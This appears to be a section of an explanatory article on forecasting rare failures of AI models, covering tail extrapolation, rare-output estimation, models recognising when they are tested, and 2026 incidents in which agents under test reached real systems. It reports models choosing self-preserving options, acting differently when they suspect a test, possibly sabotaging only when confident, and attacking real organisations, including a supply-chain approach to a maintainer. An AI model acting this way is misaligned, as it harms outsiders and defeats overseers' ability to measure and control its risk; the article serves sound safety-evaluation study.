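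#### The assumption about the tail

The straight line in step 3 is an assumption. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel shape, for which ln S is approximately a straight line at high scores. The test must also be large enough for its ten highest scores to lie where ln S is approximately straight.

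If one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that makes the model fail every time, a test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of missing all such queries. The ten highest scores then come from ordinary queries, so the line through them doesn't account for the phrase's effect. The extrapolation works when the worst queries are more extreme versions of the bad ones in the test, but it can fail badly when they differ in kind.

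A forecast from ten points is also sensitive to chance. If the highest probability in the example were 1 in 30,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, a line through the same two points would forecast 1 in 310 for 100,000 queries instead of 1 in 60.

Q(n) forecasts the largest value in a bigger random sample, so it grows with n. It isn't the worst-case risk over all allowed settings. An attacker who searches for a harmful query could find one much worse than the riskiest of a million random queries.

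#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using Claude models from 2024, they tested 100 to 1,000 queries, forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and compared each forecast with the measured maximum. They compared their method, which uses only the ten riskiest test queries, with a log-normal fit to all the test queries.

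| | Tail extrapolation | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the riskiest query, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for the chance of any harmful answer (from 1,000 queries), in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. Most errors were overestimates, which are safer than underestimates for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

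The last row of the table concerns what Jones and colleagues call aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n answers is harmful:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

The probability of at least one failure can be high even when each query is very unlikely to cause one. With 100,000 independent queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, it is 63%.

They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions, varying the instructions that set the model's role. The average error in forecasting the highest probability was 0.05, but it was 0.14 for questions where no test probability had exceeded 0.5, which are the ones a developer needs to forecast. They caution that such answers may not match behaviour in more open-ended situations.

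Most of these experiments took little compute because the tester could calculate the chance of one specific answer from the model's word probabilities in a single pass. An agent can fail in too many ways over a long episode for that calculation, so the tester has to count failures in repeated runs. When Jones and colleagues did this for ordinary answers, they drew at least 100 for each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million in all. A million agent episodes would take far more compute, and 100 runs per task can't distinguish a risk of 10⁻⁴ from one of 10⁻⁶. The method therefore seems usable for agents mainly when the agent already fails on the riskiest test tasks in at least a few percent of runs.

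The tests also covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, and they used test and deployment queries from the same distribution. The two distributions differ when users change their questions in response to the model.

#### Estimating the probability of one rare output

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimate the probability that a random input makes a model output one particular token (a word or part of a word) next. This probability is an average over inputs rather than a maximum. The model always outputs the token it rates most likely, so each input either produces the particular token or doesn't.

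They found that importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation from the model's internal activations, and that both did better than plain sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a form of multilevel splitting to the same task, for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. It also proposes a new way to score the estimates, because an underestimate can hide a real failure while an overestimate wastes auditing effort. Neither paper's method applies directly to the Astra test, because a harmful agent episode involves thousands of tokens and a judge.

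### When a model recognises the test

A face network can't tell whether anyone is testing it, but a language model often can, and it may behave differently as a result. Let r_T be its failure rate when it treats the situation as a test and r_R its failure rate when it treats the situation as real. If it takes a share u of simulated runs and a share v of real ones for tests, and nothing else differs, then

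$$\text{simulated risk}-\text{real risk}=(u-v)(r_T-r_R).$$

Suppose a model fails in 10% of the runs it thinks are real and 2% of the runs it thinks are tests, with u = 41% and v = 5%. The simulated risk is then 6.7% and the real risk is 9.6%. If the two failure rates are swapped, because the model is less careful when it thinks nothing is at stake, the simulated risk is 5.3% and the real risk is 2.4%. So test recognition can bias the estimate in either direction.

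*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one test transcript and one real one, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. The news site Forkast reports that in 2026 the testing organisation Apollo Research found signs of test recognition in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. These figures don't show a trend, because the first measures how well a model can recognise a test when asked, while the second measures how often it shows awareness of being tested.

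Anthropic found a case where models' recognition that they are in a simulation may inflate the estimated risk. It simulated an earlier incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a test, then ran two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in the simulation. Both took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, though still at rates that Anthropic calls concerning. Whenever one of the newer models took a harmful action, it had first stated that its environment was simulated. These models might have held back in a real situation, but only if they recognised it as real.

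One remedy is to count only the runs in which the model never mentions a test, but a model can recognise a test without writing it down, and the runs in which it suspects nothing may involve easier or more ordinary scenarios. Making the simulation more realistic, as Petri 2.0 is designed to do, reduces u for all runs, but small clues are hard to remove. AISI put an agent in an isolated test environment and, despite precautions, the agent worked out AISI's name, the identity of a human operator and a timeline of some of the institute's research.

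A capable model may attempt sabotage only when it is confident of success. AISI acknowledges that its scenarios might miss such sabotage, and wants to develop searches that optimise for failures while keeping the scenarios realistic. Without the realism constraint, a search could easily produce scenarios that the model recognises as fake.

### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, agents under test attacked real organisations. Help Net Security reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a breach by agents that had broken out of an internal OpenAI security test. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. An outside supplier's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake.

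AISI had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July. It had asked its agents to break into a simulated network. OpenAI explains that AISI had also given them live internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, there were 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created an account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and tried to win over the maintainer of a real software project as part of a supply-chain attack. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed incidents on the same day.

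One run can contain several actions, so the 19 actions don't mean that 16% of runs went wrong. It is also uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. If it thought they were part of the exercise, v in the formula above isn't close to zero, and a model that behaves recklessly only when it believes it is in a simulation could still do so in reality.

In a test network with internet access, only the agent's obedience and the tester's precautions protect outsiders, so testers can't assume that a simulated failure harms nobody. When a language model writes every reply to the agent's commands, as in the September test of Astra, the commands are never executed, so the attack can't reach anyone. But this simulation is less convincing, because the model has to invent output that real software would produce correctly, and a live connection gives the agent fewer reasons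 to suspect a test. Testers can keep the real software and cut the connection, as AISI did in the later network test that Mathur describes, but an agent that needs the internet for its normal work may notice the unusual conditions.
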